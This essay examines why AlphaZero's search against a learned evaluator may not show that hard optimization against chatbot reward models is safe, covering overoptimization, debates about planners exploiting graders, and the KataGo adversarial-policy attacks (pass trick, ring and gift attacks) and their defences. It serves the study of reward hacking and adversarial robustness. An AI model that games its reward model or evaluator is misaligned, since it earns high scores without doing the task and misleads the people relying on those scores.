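# Why the robustness of search in games may not transfer to learned reward models

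## How AlphaZero searches against a learned evaluator, and what is inferred from it

AlphaZero is a program that plays chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. Google's AI laboratory DeepMind announced it in December 2017. Starting from the rules and random play, it reached a superhuman level in all three games within 24 hours of training and beat a champion program in each. It matters to AI safety because of how it chooses moves. It searches through many possible continuations and scores them with a neural network. Although the scores are estimates and many are wrong, the program plays better the longer it searches.

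Companies that build chatbots also use a neural network as an evaluator. They collect judgements, from people or from other AI models, about which of two answers is better, and train a network called a reward model to predict those judgements. They then push the chatbot toward answers that the reward model scores highly. These scores are estimates too, so some people infer that if a program can search arbitrarily hard against a flawed learned evaluator and come out stronger, then hard optimization against a flawed reward model should do little harm.

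The usual reply is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good guide once people make it their target. On its own, the law would predict that AlphaZero fails, since the program targets a learned measure on every move. AlphaZero wins, so something about the games, or about how it learns them, must keep errors in the measure from dominating the search.

Search means generating many candidate moves, plans or answers and choosing among them by score. The evaluator, usually a trained neural network, supplies the scores. A value network is an evaluator that predicts the final result of a game from a position. A policy prior is a network's set of probabilities over moves or answers, and it determines which ones the search tries first. The simplest search is best-of-n, which draws n answers from a language model and keeps the one with the highest score. Researchers call the score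 being optimized the proxy reward, and the score that stands in for what people really want the gold reward. Overoptimization is the stage at which raising the proxy reward further lowers the gold reward.

### Choosing one move

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a single network that takes a board position s and returns two outputs. The first is the policy prior p, a vector that holds a probability for every move. The second is the evaluator's score v, an estimate of the result that the player to move can expect, with a loss counted as −1, a draw as 0 and a win as +1.

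AlphaZero does not simply play the move with the highest probability. It runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of the positions that can follow from the current one. The procedure comes almost unchanged from AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's slightly earlier program for Go alone, and Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, set it out in detail. Each branch of the tree is a move a in a position s. It carries a visit count N(s,a), a prior probability P(s,a) from the network, and a mean value Q(s,a). One pass through the tree, which they call a simulation, starts at the current position and at every step takes the move with the largest

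Q(s,a) + U(s,a), where U(s,a) = c · P(s,a) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a)).

The sum runs over all moves b in the position, and the constant c sets how much the search explores. When a pass reaches a position outside the tree, the program adds the position and runs the network on it once. It then carries v back up the path, updating each Q to the mean of all the evaluations made below it. If the new position ends the game, the program uses the true result under the rules in place of v.

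Suppose c = 1 and a position has 800 visits, so that the square root is about 28. An untried move with a prior of 20% would have a bonus U of about 5.7. Q runs only from −1 to +1, so no difference in Q can outweigh that bonus, and the search will have tried the move long before the position reaches 800 visits. A move with a prior of 0.01% has a bonus of 0.003 and will normally stay untried. As a move gets more visits, its bonus shrinks and the search's choice depends mainly on Q.

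In training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move, then drew a move with probability proportional to its visit count. In matches, it played the most visited move. A move keeps collecting visits only if its mean evaluation stays high as the search adds the positions that follow. One inflated score is therefore rarely enough, because the positions after the opponent's best replies have to score well too.

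AlphaZero uses the rules of the game to work out which position a sequence of moves leads to, to determine whether the game is over, and to score the finished game. The rules also fix the legal moves, and the program sets the probability of every illegal move to zero. This gives AlphaZero a closed action space, a set of permitted actions none of which can alter the rules or the scorer. In chess, this is true of all 4,672 moves that the network's output has room for.

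### Learning from finished games

The network starts with random parameters, so the first games are nonsense. AlphaZero plays both sides itself, with a fresh search for every move, until the game ends. This is self-play. The rules then supply the terminal outcome z, the true final result. For every position in the game the program keeps the search's move probabilities π, taken from the visit counts, together with z from the point of view of the player to move. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to lower the loss

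l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖².

The term (z − v)² is the squared error of the forecast. If the network valued a position at v = 0.6, the term is 2.56 if the player went on to lose and 0.16 if the player won. The term −πᵀ log p is a cross-entropy, which is smallest when the network's move probabilities match those of the search. If the network gave a move a probability of 5% and the search spent 60% of its visits on it, training raises that probability. The last term keeps the parameters small, and its c is a different constant from the one in the search formula.

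Silver and colleagues describe the loop as a form of policy iteration, a classic method that alternates between improving a way of playing and measuring how good it is. Search improves on the network's raw choices, and the result of the game measures the improved play. The network is trained on both, so the next search starts from a better network. The gain from search is large. AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 3,055 when its network played its most probable move without search, and 5,185 when it searched for five seconds a move. A lead of 200 Elo points means winning about three games in four.

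In the 2017 experiments, AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, or more than 1,300 a second. It played 24 million games of shogi in twelve hours and 21 million of Go in 34. DeepMind generated the games on 5,000 of Google's specialised chips (TPUs). Each of the 700,000 training steps used 4,096 positions. Silver, Hubert and colleagues trained AlphaZero on Go for 13 days for the final version of the work, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, published in *Science* in December 2018.

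These labels fall where they can correct the evaluator's errors. Suppose v is too high for some kind of position. The search picks moves by Q, so it steers games toward positions of that kind. Some of those games end in defeat, which adds a −1 to the training data for the positions that the network overrated. Corrective data means true labels on the outputs that search has favoured. AlphaZero produces millions of these labels and needs only computing time to do so.

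AlphaGo Zero could have undermined this by resigning games to save time once the search value fell below a threshold, because in a resigned game the evaluator in effect supplies its own label. The program therefore could not resign in 10% of its games, and it used those games to set the threshold, keeping the share of resignations in winnable positions below 5%.

### What happens to the errors as search grows

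Neural networks give a richer evaluation than the hand-built formulas of older chess engines, but they also make odd mistakes. Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero's search method compensates for these mistakes. Traditional engines such as Stockfish, the champion chess program that AlphaZero beat, use alpha-beta search, which computes a minimax by taking the best option at each level for the player to move. A single bad evaluation can reach the root of the tree this way, and the largest error is the most likely to do so. AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which averages the evaluations in a subtree, so the errors tend to cancel. With 100 independent errors of standard deviation 1, the average is off by about 0.1, while the largest single error is about 2.5.

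That arithmetic assumes the errors are independent. If the network misjudges a family of positions in the same direction, and the subtree contains only those positions, the average is as wrong as the individual evaluations. Best-of-n takes the maximum over single scores without averaging, so in this respect it resembles the method that AlphaZero replaced.

A stronger argument on LessWrong, a web forum where people discuss AI safety, is that tree search with enough simulations converges on the true game tree, which eliminates the evaluator's errors. In the search formula, the bonus U for a neglected move grows with the square root of the total visits, so the search eventually tries every move with a prior above zero. The games are finite because the programs cut off very long ones (AlphaGo Zero stopped at 722 moves), so the tree would eventually contain every line of play to its last move.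 The network evaluates a position only once, when the search adds it to the tree. Later simulations go deeper, and those that reach the end of a game return its true result.

Weak moves count for less and less in the averages as the search continues. If a move is worse than the best one by Δ, the search returns to it only until its bonus no longer covers the gap, at roughly c · P · √N / Δ visits out of N. With c = 1, a prior of 10% and a gap of 0.2, that is about 500 visits in a million. So the mean value of each position approaches the value of its best move, and the means approach the results of perfect play, starting at the bottom of the tree. In this picture, the network only saves time. One participant in the forum discussion compared it to a cache, which stores answers so that a program doesn't have to compute them again.

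Nobody can run a search that far. Eight hundred simulations add at most 800 positions to the tree, and Claude Shannon estimated that there are 10¹²⁰ possible chess games. For most of a game, AlphaZero chooses moves using estimated scores, and true results reach the search mainly near the end. The convergence argument shows a direction of improvement, since each extra simulation replaces an estimate with a better-founded one and every line of play ends in a true result.

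Every step of this search needs exact rules. Without them, the program cannot determine which position follows from a move, and searching deeper only adds guesses based on earlier guesses. The search also needs a terminal outcome to replace the evaluator's estimates. Best-of-n against a reward model has no such outcome, because the answer is already complete when the reward model scores it, and no further move would reveal its true quality. As n grows without limit, best-of-n converges on the answer that the reward model scores highest among all those the language model can produce, whatever errors the score contains.

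### A toy example

A small calculation shows how search with a poor evaluator can succeed and how it can fail. Suppose each candidate has a true value V, drawn from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The evaluator returns S = V + E, where the error E is drawn independently from the same distribution, so half the variance of its scores is noise. The search scores 100 candidates and keeps the one with the highest S.

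The scores have a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41. The highest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51, so the winning score averages about 3.55. Value and error contribute equally to the score, so a candidate's expected true value is half its score, or about 1.77 for the winner. Decision theorists call this overestimate of the winner's value the optimizer's curse. The winner is still much better than a random candidate, whose true value averages 0. More search always helps with this kind of noise, and with 10,000 candidates the winner's average true value rises to 2.72.

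The evaluator could also have a rare flaw. If one candidate in 1,000 has a true value of 0 but gets a higher score than any ordinary candidate ever does, search will choose such a candidate whenever one is among the n, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Candidates (n) | True value of the winner, ordinary noise only | Chance that a flawed candidate is present | Expected true value of the winner with the flaw |
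|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1% | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 9.5% | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 63% | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | over 99.9% | about 0 |

The expected true value peaks at about 1.6, between 100 and 200 candidates, and then collapses, while the winner's average score keeps rising. Someone who tested the evaluator at n = 10 would see nothing wrong in 99 runs out of 100 and might reasonably decide to search more candidates. The peak would come earlier if the flawed candidates were harmful rather than useless.

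The same hard search makes the flaw easy to repair. Someone checks the winner at n = 10,000, finds it worthless, and retrains the evaluator with its true value. On average ten of the 10,000 candidates share the flaw, so the retraining has to lower the scores of all ten, not only the one that was checked. If it does, the error is gone and the second column of the table applies again. Search found the flaw with one label, whereas checking candidates at random would have taken about 1,000. Real evaluators have more than one kind of flaw, and each round of search and labelling exposes whichever kind currently scores highest.

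AlphaZero goes through such rounds continuously throughout training, whereas a reward model trained once and then frozen goes through none.

### Whether a planner attacks its own value function

The toy example assumes that the search will choose the flawed candidate if it can. LessWrong contributors have argued at length about whether a capable agent would plan this way.

In *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, TurnTrout (the alignment researcher Alex Turner) criticises two common designs. In one, an agent optimizes for the output of a grader, a component that evaluates plans. In the other, the designers fix a utility function and the agent takes the highest-scoring of all possible plans (the argmax). Both designs give the agent a reason to look for adversarial inputs, plans that score well by exploiting the grader's errors. His example is a plan to manipulate a simulated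 human judge into giving a high mark. TurnTrout is fairly sure that nobody will build a grader robust to this, and he calls both designs doomed. He does not think alignment itself is doomed, because he thinks the problem comes from these designs.

Other contributors see the same problem in almost every reinforcement learning agent. Their standard case is much like AlphaZero, with one network that proposes actions, another that predicts what will follow, a value network that rates the outcomes, and a tree search that returns the action with the best rating. "Attack" is a metaphor here, because the search simply returns whichever plan the value network rates highest, even if that plan is strange and a sound one was available.

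The opposing camp replies that a sensible agent would not generate every plan and take the top-scoring one. A commenter under TurnTrout's essay imagines an agent that can reason about its own planning. It would foresee that this method yields a plan that fools the grader and achieves little, so it would reject the method. People similarly build on strategies that have worked for them and do not pay anyone to devise the most convincing-looking plan imaginable.

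Much of the argument turned on an imaginary agent trained to make diamonds, whose value function also gives the highest score to certain fakes, called Liemonds. Those who trust reflective planning expect the agent to keep making diamonds, because its training rewarded thoughts about geology and production and never rewarded the thought of finding a loophole in its own idea of a diamond. Their opponents answer that the agent could find a loophole without looking for one. Conditions after training differ from those during training, and the agent may come across an easy way to make Liemonds in its ordinary planning. It would treat this as just another good idea, since its value function counts a Liemond as a diamond.

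Another example from the same discussions is closer to language models. Suppose a generative model draws 10,000 pictures of faces, and we keep the five that an easily fooled face classifier scores highest. One participant bet that all five would still be faces, because the generator hardly ever produces the weird patterns that fool classifiers. The other accepted the prediction but asked how much selection it would hold for. Picking the best of 10,000 amounts to about 13 bits of selection (the base-2 logarithm of 10,000). The scheme is safe if the generator produces a fooling picture only under more selection than that, but neither participant knew how much it would take. In the toy example, a flawed candidate turns up once in 1,000, which is 10 bits, so a 13-bit search finds it. The policy prior protects a search only up to some amount of selection, which has to be measured.

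The prior can also learn the evaluator's mistakes. One contributor described a value network that overrates blue diamonds. Training against it pushes the acting network toward anything blue, and in a room with a bucket of blue paint the agent may start painting its diamonds. AlphaZero's prior is open to the same problem because it learns to copy a search that relies on v, and only z brings in information from outside that loop.

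One participant disputed that AlphaZero directly optimizes reward. In this view, training on wins and losses produces an evaluator, search amplifies it, and the whole system may end up pursuing something that was only correlated with winning, such as capturing pieces. The reply was the convergence argument, along with the observation that older Go and chess programs, which also used Monte Carlo tree search, would give up territory or pieces when ahead to secure the win. They did this because the search passed only wins and losses up the tree, not the margin of victory.

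AlphaZero's games suggest that it learned to pursue winning rather than capturing pieces. In *AlphaZero*, a post on DeepMind's website, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) note that the system seems to value material less than modern players do and will sacrifice pieces early for gains that come much later. A system whose goal was to capture pieces would not do that. The millions of finished training games tied the evaluator to winning much more than any single search did, since 800 simulations from the opening almost never reach a true result.

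*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* treats the matter as one of degree.

That essay (2023), published by the research organisation FAR AI, considers a main system that relies on a helper, such as a reward model. The main system is more likely to exploit the helper when the helper directly provides its training signal, or when the main system has situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances). Exploitation is less likely when the main system pursues a goal that is largely independent of the helper's output. The main system's ability also matters, including the computing power available for developing an exploit. By these criteria, a chatbot being trained against a reward model is near the risky end. So is AlphaZero, because its search uses v at nearly every step. This suggests that AlphaZero is safe because it is supplied with true game results, not because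 its evaluator is under little pressure.

### Five inferences

No author sets out the hopeful case step by step. The five claims here are a reconstruction of what someone has to believe to conclude from AlphaZero's success that hard search against a reward model is safe.

1. Search can profit from an imperfect evaluator. This claim has the best support. AlphaGo Zero gained 2,130 Elo points from search with an evaluator that was far from perfect. The toy example shows a gain as well, and it contains neither rules nor finished games. The claim should therefore hold for reward models too, at least for modest amounts of search.

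2. More search keeps paying. Silver and colleagues plotted playing strength against thinking time and found that AlphaZero made better use of extra time than Stockfish or Elmo, the champion shogi program. In the *Science* paper, Silver and colleagues cut AlphaZero's time instead. It still beat Stockfish with a tenth of its opponent's time, and it won 46% of its games against Elmo with a hundredth. In games there is a reason to expect the gains to continue, since deeper search replaces estimates with results. A frozen reward model offers no such reason, and a curve that rises over the first hundred candidates can still turn down later.

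3. The policy prior keeps search where the evaluator is accurate. The value network learned from games that the same prior had steered, so the positions in a new search resemble the ones it trained on. AlphaZero is also very selective: it examined about 60,000 chess positions a second against Stockfish's 60 million. But DeepMind did not want the prior to close off too much. In AlphaGo Zero's self-play, random noise made up a quarter of the prior at the current position, so that any move might get a try. The opponent, too, chooses half the moves and can lead the game somewhere unfamiliar. With chatbots there is a further difficulty, because reinforcement learning against a reward model changes the prior itself, and whatever protection the original model gave can wear away as training goes on.

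4. Training finds and corrects the errors that search exploits. For this the labels have to be true, and they have to fall on what the search chose. Self-play meets both conditions and still leaves a gap, because the two players share one network. If the network overrates a position and neither side's search finds the refutation, the overrated side may go on to win, and then z confirms the mistake. For a reward model the labels come from people or from other models, who cost money and make errors of their own.

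5. Superhuman average results mean the evaluator has no large errors. DeepMind did look for weaknesses. In the main chess match of 2018 AlphaZero won 155 games out of 1,000 and lost six, and Silver and colleagues then played further matches expressly to verify its robustness. They began games from common human openings and from the opening positions of a computer chess championship. They also brought in a newer version of Stockfish and another with a strong opening book, and AlphaZero won every match. All these opponents were playing ordinary good chess, though, and none of them had any information about where AlphaZero's evaluator goes wrong. An error that surfaces once in 10,000 games has about a 90% chance of staying hidden through a match of 1,000. To find it, one needs an opponent that does nothing but look for it. Researchers later built such opponents, which they call adversarial policies,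 and set them against Go programs of AlphaZero's kind.

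## KataGo: a superhuman Go program with an exploitable evaluator

KataGo, an open-source Go program that David Wu released in 2019, learns and searches much as AlphaZero does. In 2022 it was the strongest publicly available Go program. It has all the advantages that games offer: exact rules, a true result for every game, unlimited fresh play, and opponents who can only place a stone or pass. Researchers from FAR AI, MIT, Berkeley and elsewhere nevertheless trained a program that wins more than 97% of its games against a superhuman KataGo but loses to human amateurs.

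### Training an opponent against a frozen target

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) froze KataGo (the "victim") and trained a second program (the "adversary") to beat it. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its parameters, and it played by the same rules as KataGo.

The adversary was trained like AlphaZero, with a few changes. Its training data included only its own moves, so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. AlphaZero's search uses one network to choose both sides' moves, but the adversary's search used KataGo's network for KataGo's turns, so it planned against its actual opponent. To save computing power, the simulated KataGo chose moves directly from its policy prior, without searching, even when the real KataGo searched.

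A network with random parameters loses nearly every game to a strong program and learns little from those games. Wang and colleagues therefore first trained the adversary against an early version of KataGo and switched to a stronger version whenever the adversary's win rate passed a threshold. Once the adversary could beat the latest network, they increased KataGo's search, up to 131,072 visits (simulations) per move. About 64 visits per move are enough to make a strong KataGo network superhuman.

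### A win on a technicality

The first adversary found a trick with passing. Two passes in a row end a game of Go. Human players then agree on which stones are dead, meaning the opponent would capture them if play continued, and remove them before counting. Programs need an automatic rule, and the experiments used a form of Tromp-Taylor scoring, a standard in computer Go. Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) explain in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* that this scorer removes a stone only if it is provably dead, and credits an empty region to a player only if that player's stones alone border it.

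The adversary secured one corner, let KataGo take the rest of the board, placed a few hopeless stones there and passed. If KataGo also passed, the game ended. KataGo's empty territory then counted for neither player because it bordered the hopeless stones, so the adversary's corner was enough to win. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Training it took 20.4 days on a V100 graphics processor (GPU), or 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

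In a LessWrong discussion of the result, titled *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, Go players objected that KataGo had won these games by any rules that people use. One of the researchers replied that KataGo had trained under several sets of rules, including this one, and that its network receives the current rules as an input. Both sides agreed that search fixes the problem. KataGo only needs to search the line in which it passes and the opponent passes too, which the rules score as a loss.

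The dispute shows two limits of exact rules. First, they correct a learned evaluator only where the search reaches the final score. Here the final score was two passes away, yet the network had not learned it, probably because such positions are rare in self-play. Second, the exact rule is a simplified version of what human players mean by winning, written so that a machine can apply it, and its result can be wrong by their standards. One commenter argued that KataGo's passing suited its human users better than perfect play under the formal rule would have.

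Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo so that it could pass only when it had no useful move left. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version, and the team began training again. Gleave recalls, in the LessWrong comments on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, that they considered cancelling the run but kept it going because they had idle GPUs. A few days later, the adversary's win rate jumped.

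### The ring that looks safe

A connected group of stones stays on the board as long as it touches an empty point, called a liberty. A player who fills the last liberty captures the group. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, is permanently safe from capture because the opponent cannot fill both at once.

The second adversary steers KataGo into building a large group that forms a ring, usually around some of the adversary's own stones. KataGo's network wrongly rates such a ring as almost impossible to capture. While KataGo plays elsewhere, the adversary slowly surrounds the ring, fills its liberties and captures it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning is above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

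Wang and colleagues measured how the attack fares as KataGo searches more. The adversary used 600 visits a move throughout.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (network alone) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

With 50 games, the last two figures could be off by a dozen points either way, but the decline is clear. The adversary also won less often as KataGo searched more at smaller budgets. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Training this adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

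Search helps less here than against the passing trick. The capture can be many moves away, and the network overrates every position before it because each contains the ring, so averaging their values does not help. A human player can use a general rule instead of searching so deep. As a commenter on LessWrong observed, someone who sees a group with 23 liberties racing to capture one with 22 knows which will win. KataGo may lack such a rule for rings and have only an estimate that usually matches it.

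Other superhuman Go programs share this weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. An experienced Go player in the same LessWrong discussion thought these rates were low because the adversary had memorised KataGo's habits. Another program misjudges the same final positions, but it may happen to play a different move earlier and spoil the plan without any sign that it has recognised the danger.

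People transfer the attack to other Go programs more reliably than the adversary does. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and an amateur Go player, studied the adversary's games and learned to play the attack unaided. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and once won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits of search per move. Other players have since used the attack on ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

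AlphaZero is not publicly available, but DeepMind researchers had attacked an in-house replica in a similar way. Wang and colleagues report that this attack won 90% of games against the network without search and 65% against the network with 800 visits of search. They judge the replica to be at least as strong as a top-200 professional at 800 visits.

### Three defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from positions in which a ring attack was under way, and they later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. These games supplied the corrective data that ordinary self-play lacked. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new KataGo network using 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, still by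 capturing rings.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later networks, along with two others.

In FAR AI's tests of the KataGo developers' method, an adversary trained against the December 2023 network won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. *Beyond the Board*, FAR AI's summary of the work, reports that the win rate fell to 27% at 65,536 visits. Another adversary learned a new attack, the "gift" attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones and then cannot legally recapture. The developers added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024, but a new adversary then beat the May 2024 network with a larger, oblong ring.

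The second defence was an arms race. In each of nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo with the latest adversary as its opponent in 18% of games, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. Given some search, each new KataGo beat every earlier adversary most of the time. But at 65,536 visits, the last KataGo still lost 42% of its games to the final adversary, which was trained with about a quarter as much computing power. A new adversary, trained separately from the arms race with under 5% of the computing power used to train the defender, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

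For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues changed the network's architecture. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods and so might fail to recognise a long ring of stones. They trained a new Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate any two points on the board directly. It was somewhat weaker than KataGo. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, rates it just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits. A new adversary won 78% of games against the transformer program when it used 65,536 visits.

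| Defence | New adversary's method | Visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, network of May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| Same, network of December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same, network of December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Same, network of May 2024 | Large ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of arms race | Small group inside the ring | 65,536 | 42% |
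| Transformer network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The third result makes convolution an unlikely cause. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a network that combines convolutional and transformer layers. According to Tseng and colleagues, it handles ring positions better than a convolutional network of similar size but still gets some wrong. They suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program faces only opponents that play the way it does.

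KataGo's developer gave a more detailed explanation in the LessWrong comments on *Beyond the Board*. Rings differ in size, number of eyes, the liberties of nearby groups, and in other ways, so the number of distinct situations is enormous. Ordinary fights vary as widely, but they come up constantly in self-play, while rings are rare. What the network learns from ordinary fights doesn't carry over to rings well enough, and an adversary finds one or two of the many resulting gaps and keeps exploiting them.

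Corrections also spread slowly to earlier positions in a game. The same developer, lightvector, wrote in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* on a Go forum that a newly trained network had improved mostly in positions a few moves from the final capture. An early position gets the right training label only if the players go on to find the capture, and they find it only if the network already judges the later positions correctly. Each generation of the network therefore extends the correction to slightly earlier positions.

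The gift attack involves superko, a rule against repeating an earlier board position. Superko has several versions, and the choice among them almost never affects the value of a position. KataGo's developer examined the network's raw output in the gift positions and found that it did not change when he switched versions. KataGo's search applies the rule exactly, and because the blind spot is only two or three moves deep, more search corrects it more easily than it corrects the misjudgement of rings.

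These results only partly support the fourth inference, that training finds and corrects the errors that search exploits. Self-play alone did not correct the ring error. KataGo learns to resist a known exploit with relatively little computing power once someone supplies true labels on it. In the arms race run by Tseng and colleagues, searching for new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training the network to resist a fixed attack. Yet several generations of corrected networks each lost to a new variant.

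KataGo's update log lists a strong model in March 2026, which an outside contributor trained mostly on the project's public data. It also lists a larger model in April 2026, which now generates self-play games. The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so their win rates do not apply to these models.

Both research teams suggested training against a varied population of opponents instead of a single copy. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test of this in Street Fighter, a two-player fighting game. One method, league training, keeps a pool of past and specialised opponents. The other, policy-space response oracles, repeatedly adds a player trained to beat the current pool. Both methods made agents harder to exploit than single-player training did, but a newly trained exploiter still won more than half its games against every agent. This is broadly consistent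 with the findings in Go, though the evidence is indirect because the two games are very different.

### Errors that search hides

Nobody knows the true value of most Go positions, so researchers see an evaluation error only when somebody exploits it. Small solved games don't have this problem. In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) trained AlphaZero on Connect Four and on three-by-three and four-by-four tic-tac-toe, and compared its forecasts with the true results.

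The program soon played ordinary tic-tac-toe optimally with search, but its value network was badly wrong on about 4% of all legal positions. In these, its squared error was above 3 out of a possible 4, meaning that it confidently predicted a loss in a won position or a win in a lost one. The errors were largest in positions that rarely or never came up in training.

The network's two outputs also contradicted each other in some positions, where the policy prior put most of its weight on the winning move but the value network predicted that the player would lose. AlphaZero's loss function allows this because nothing in it ties the two outputs together. Grupen and colleagues call this policy-value misalignment and measured it as the KL divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between the move probabilities from search and those implied by the values of the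 positions one move ahead.

To find such errors in the two larger games, they had a trained program play 100,000 games against itself, choosing the move that its search rated lowest. This led it into parts of the game that training had covered poorly. They found 10,241 endgame positions with a squared error above 1 on the four-by-four board and 52,768 in Connect Four. All three programs that they trained separately had the same weak positions on the four-by-four board.

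They also tested a remedy in which the program sometimes chose its training moves with the value network instead of search. It also trained on rotated, mirrored or colour-swapped copies of positions that the value network evaluated inconsistently. This cut the average error on the weak positions by 55% on the four-by-four board and 45% in Connect Four. In ordinary tic-tac-toe, starting training games from random legal positions made the value network almost perfect. Wider coverage therefore corrects the evaluator when the game is small enough to cover, but Go is too large. The networks in these experiments were tiny and search ran for only 25 or 50 simulations a move, so the percentages are weak evidence about KataGo, although the mechanism does match the developer's account of rings.

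*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) also examines the gap between strong play and perfect play. It draws on Zhou and Riis, who argue that self-play can produce a champion that never becomes an expert, and on Trudeau and Bowling, who found that starting every game from the opening teaches the network too little about later positions.

The fifth inference, that superhuman average results rule out large errors, is therefore false. KataGo beats every human professional in ordinary play, but it estimates a 99% chance of winning in some positions that an amateur can see are lost. Many professionals and enthusiasts used it between 2019 and 2022, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them found this weakness.

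### Who gains when the evaluator is wrong

KataGo's search uses the value network to win, not to find the network's errors, and a false forecast can lose it the game. For the adversary, each serious misjudgement by KataGo was a chance to win. FAR AI argues that a chatbot in training against a reward model is in the adversary's position. Gleave and colleagues write that if the helper that supplies the feedback has exploitable errors, the main system earns a higher rating by exploiting them than by doing the task.

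*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) applies the argument to several training methods and rates each by the main system's ability and incentive to exploit the helper. Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model gets "medium" for ability and "high" for incentive. Imitation learning, which trains a model to copy human examples, gets "low" for incentive because the model gains nothing by fooling anyone. These ratings are FAR AI's judgement rather than measurements. FAR AI also estimated a 20% chance that researchers would solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that they would do so afterwards, and a 35% chance that they never would.

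The essay also contains the best support for the reply, familiar from the LessWrong dispute about planners, that an ordinary planner has no incentive to seek out its evaluator's errors. Iterated distillation and amplification is a proposal to strengthen a model by letting it ask questions of copies of itself. The model has an incentive to avoid questions that would make its copies fail, because it needs good answers. KataGo's search is in much the same situation with its own value network.

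The reply is right for KataGo in ordinary play, and the scale of its scores may help explain why. KataGo's forecast of winning cannot exceed 100%. If a sound move already has a 99% forecast, a flawed position can score at most one percentage point higher, so the search gains almost nothing by steering toward it. Reward models usually give scores without a ceiling, so a flawed answer can outscore every sound one by a wide margin.

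The reply fails for a model in training because the adversary had no motive either. It began as a random network with no information about rings or KataGo's weaknesses. Training strengthened whatever moves had come before a win, which eventually were the moves that built and captured rings. Reinforcement learning against a reward model similarly strengthens whatever earns a high score, whether or not the model represents why the score is high. The essay similarly notes that the "adversary" may in practice be a fairly stupid optimization process.

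Some differences between KataGo and a reward model make exploitation less likely for the reward model, and others make it more likely. With a seventh of KataGo's computing power, the adversary had little hope of outplaying it, so exploiting KataGo's blunders was its only practical way to win. A chatbot can raise its score by giving better answers, and it may do so for a long time before exploiting the reward model's errors becomes easier. It also starts from a model that already writes sensible text, and developers can penalise it for moving too far from that model. On the other hand, the adversary had to capture real stones under exact rules, and KataGo could lose less often by searching deeper, which a reward model scoring finished answers cannot do.

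In the LessWrong discussion, a critic whom Gleave addresses as Ryan accepted that the policy will attack the reward model but doubted that this matters much. He argued that people keep labelling the policy's latest outputs and each round of labels repairs the latest exploit, so training just needs more labels. Gleave largely agreed for the ordinary case, writing that at worst the policy would move from one exploit to the next and be useless, though probably not very dangerous. He expected trouble where people cannot judge the outputs themselves, and he thought exploitable overseers might make the number of labels needed grow exponentially instead of linearly.

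The Go experiments give some idea of the effort involved. Finding the next exploit was the hardest part there, and with a reward model the policy's own training does that without extra work, which favours Ryan. But the labels in Go were free, exact and available in any quantity, and nine rounds of training on them did not eliminate a single family of errors that a person can explain to a beginner.

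## Game programs that learn without exact rules or without fresh play

KataGo's evaluator had a serious flaw even though KataGo had every advantage that games supply. Other researchers have removed one of these advantages from a game-playing program and measured how much worse it played. Removing the exact rules from AlphaZero's search did little harm in board games. Programs that learned only from games they had not played themselves did far worse, even when those games were good.

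### Searching without the rules

MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, replaced the rules inside AlphaZero's search with a neural network (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*).

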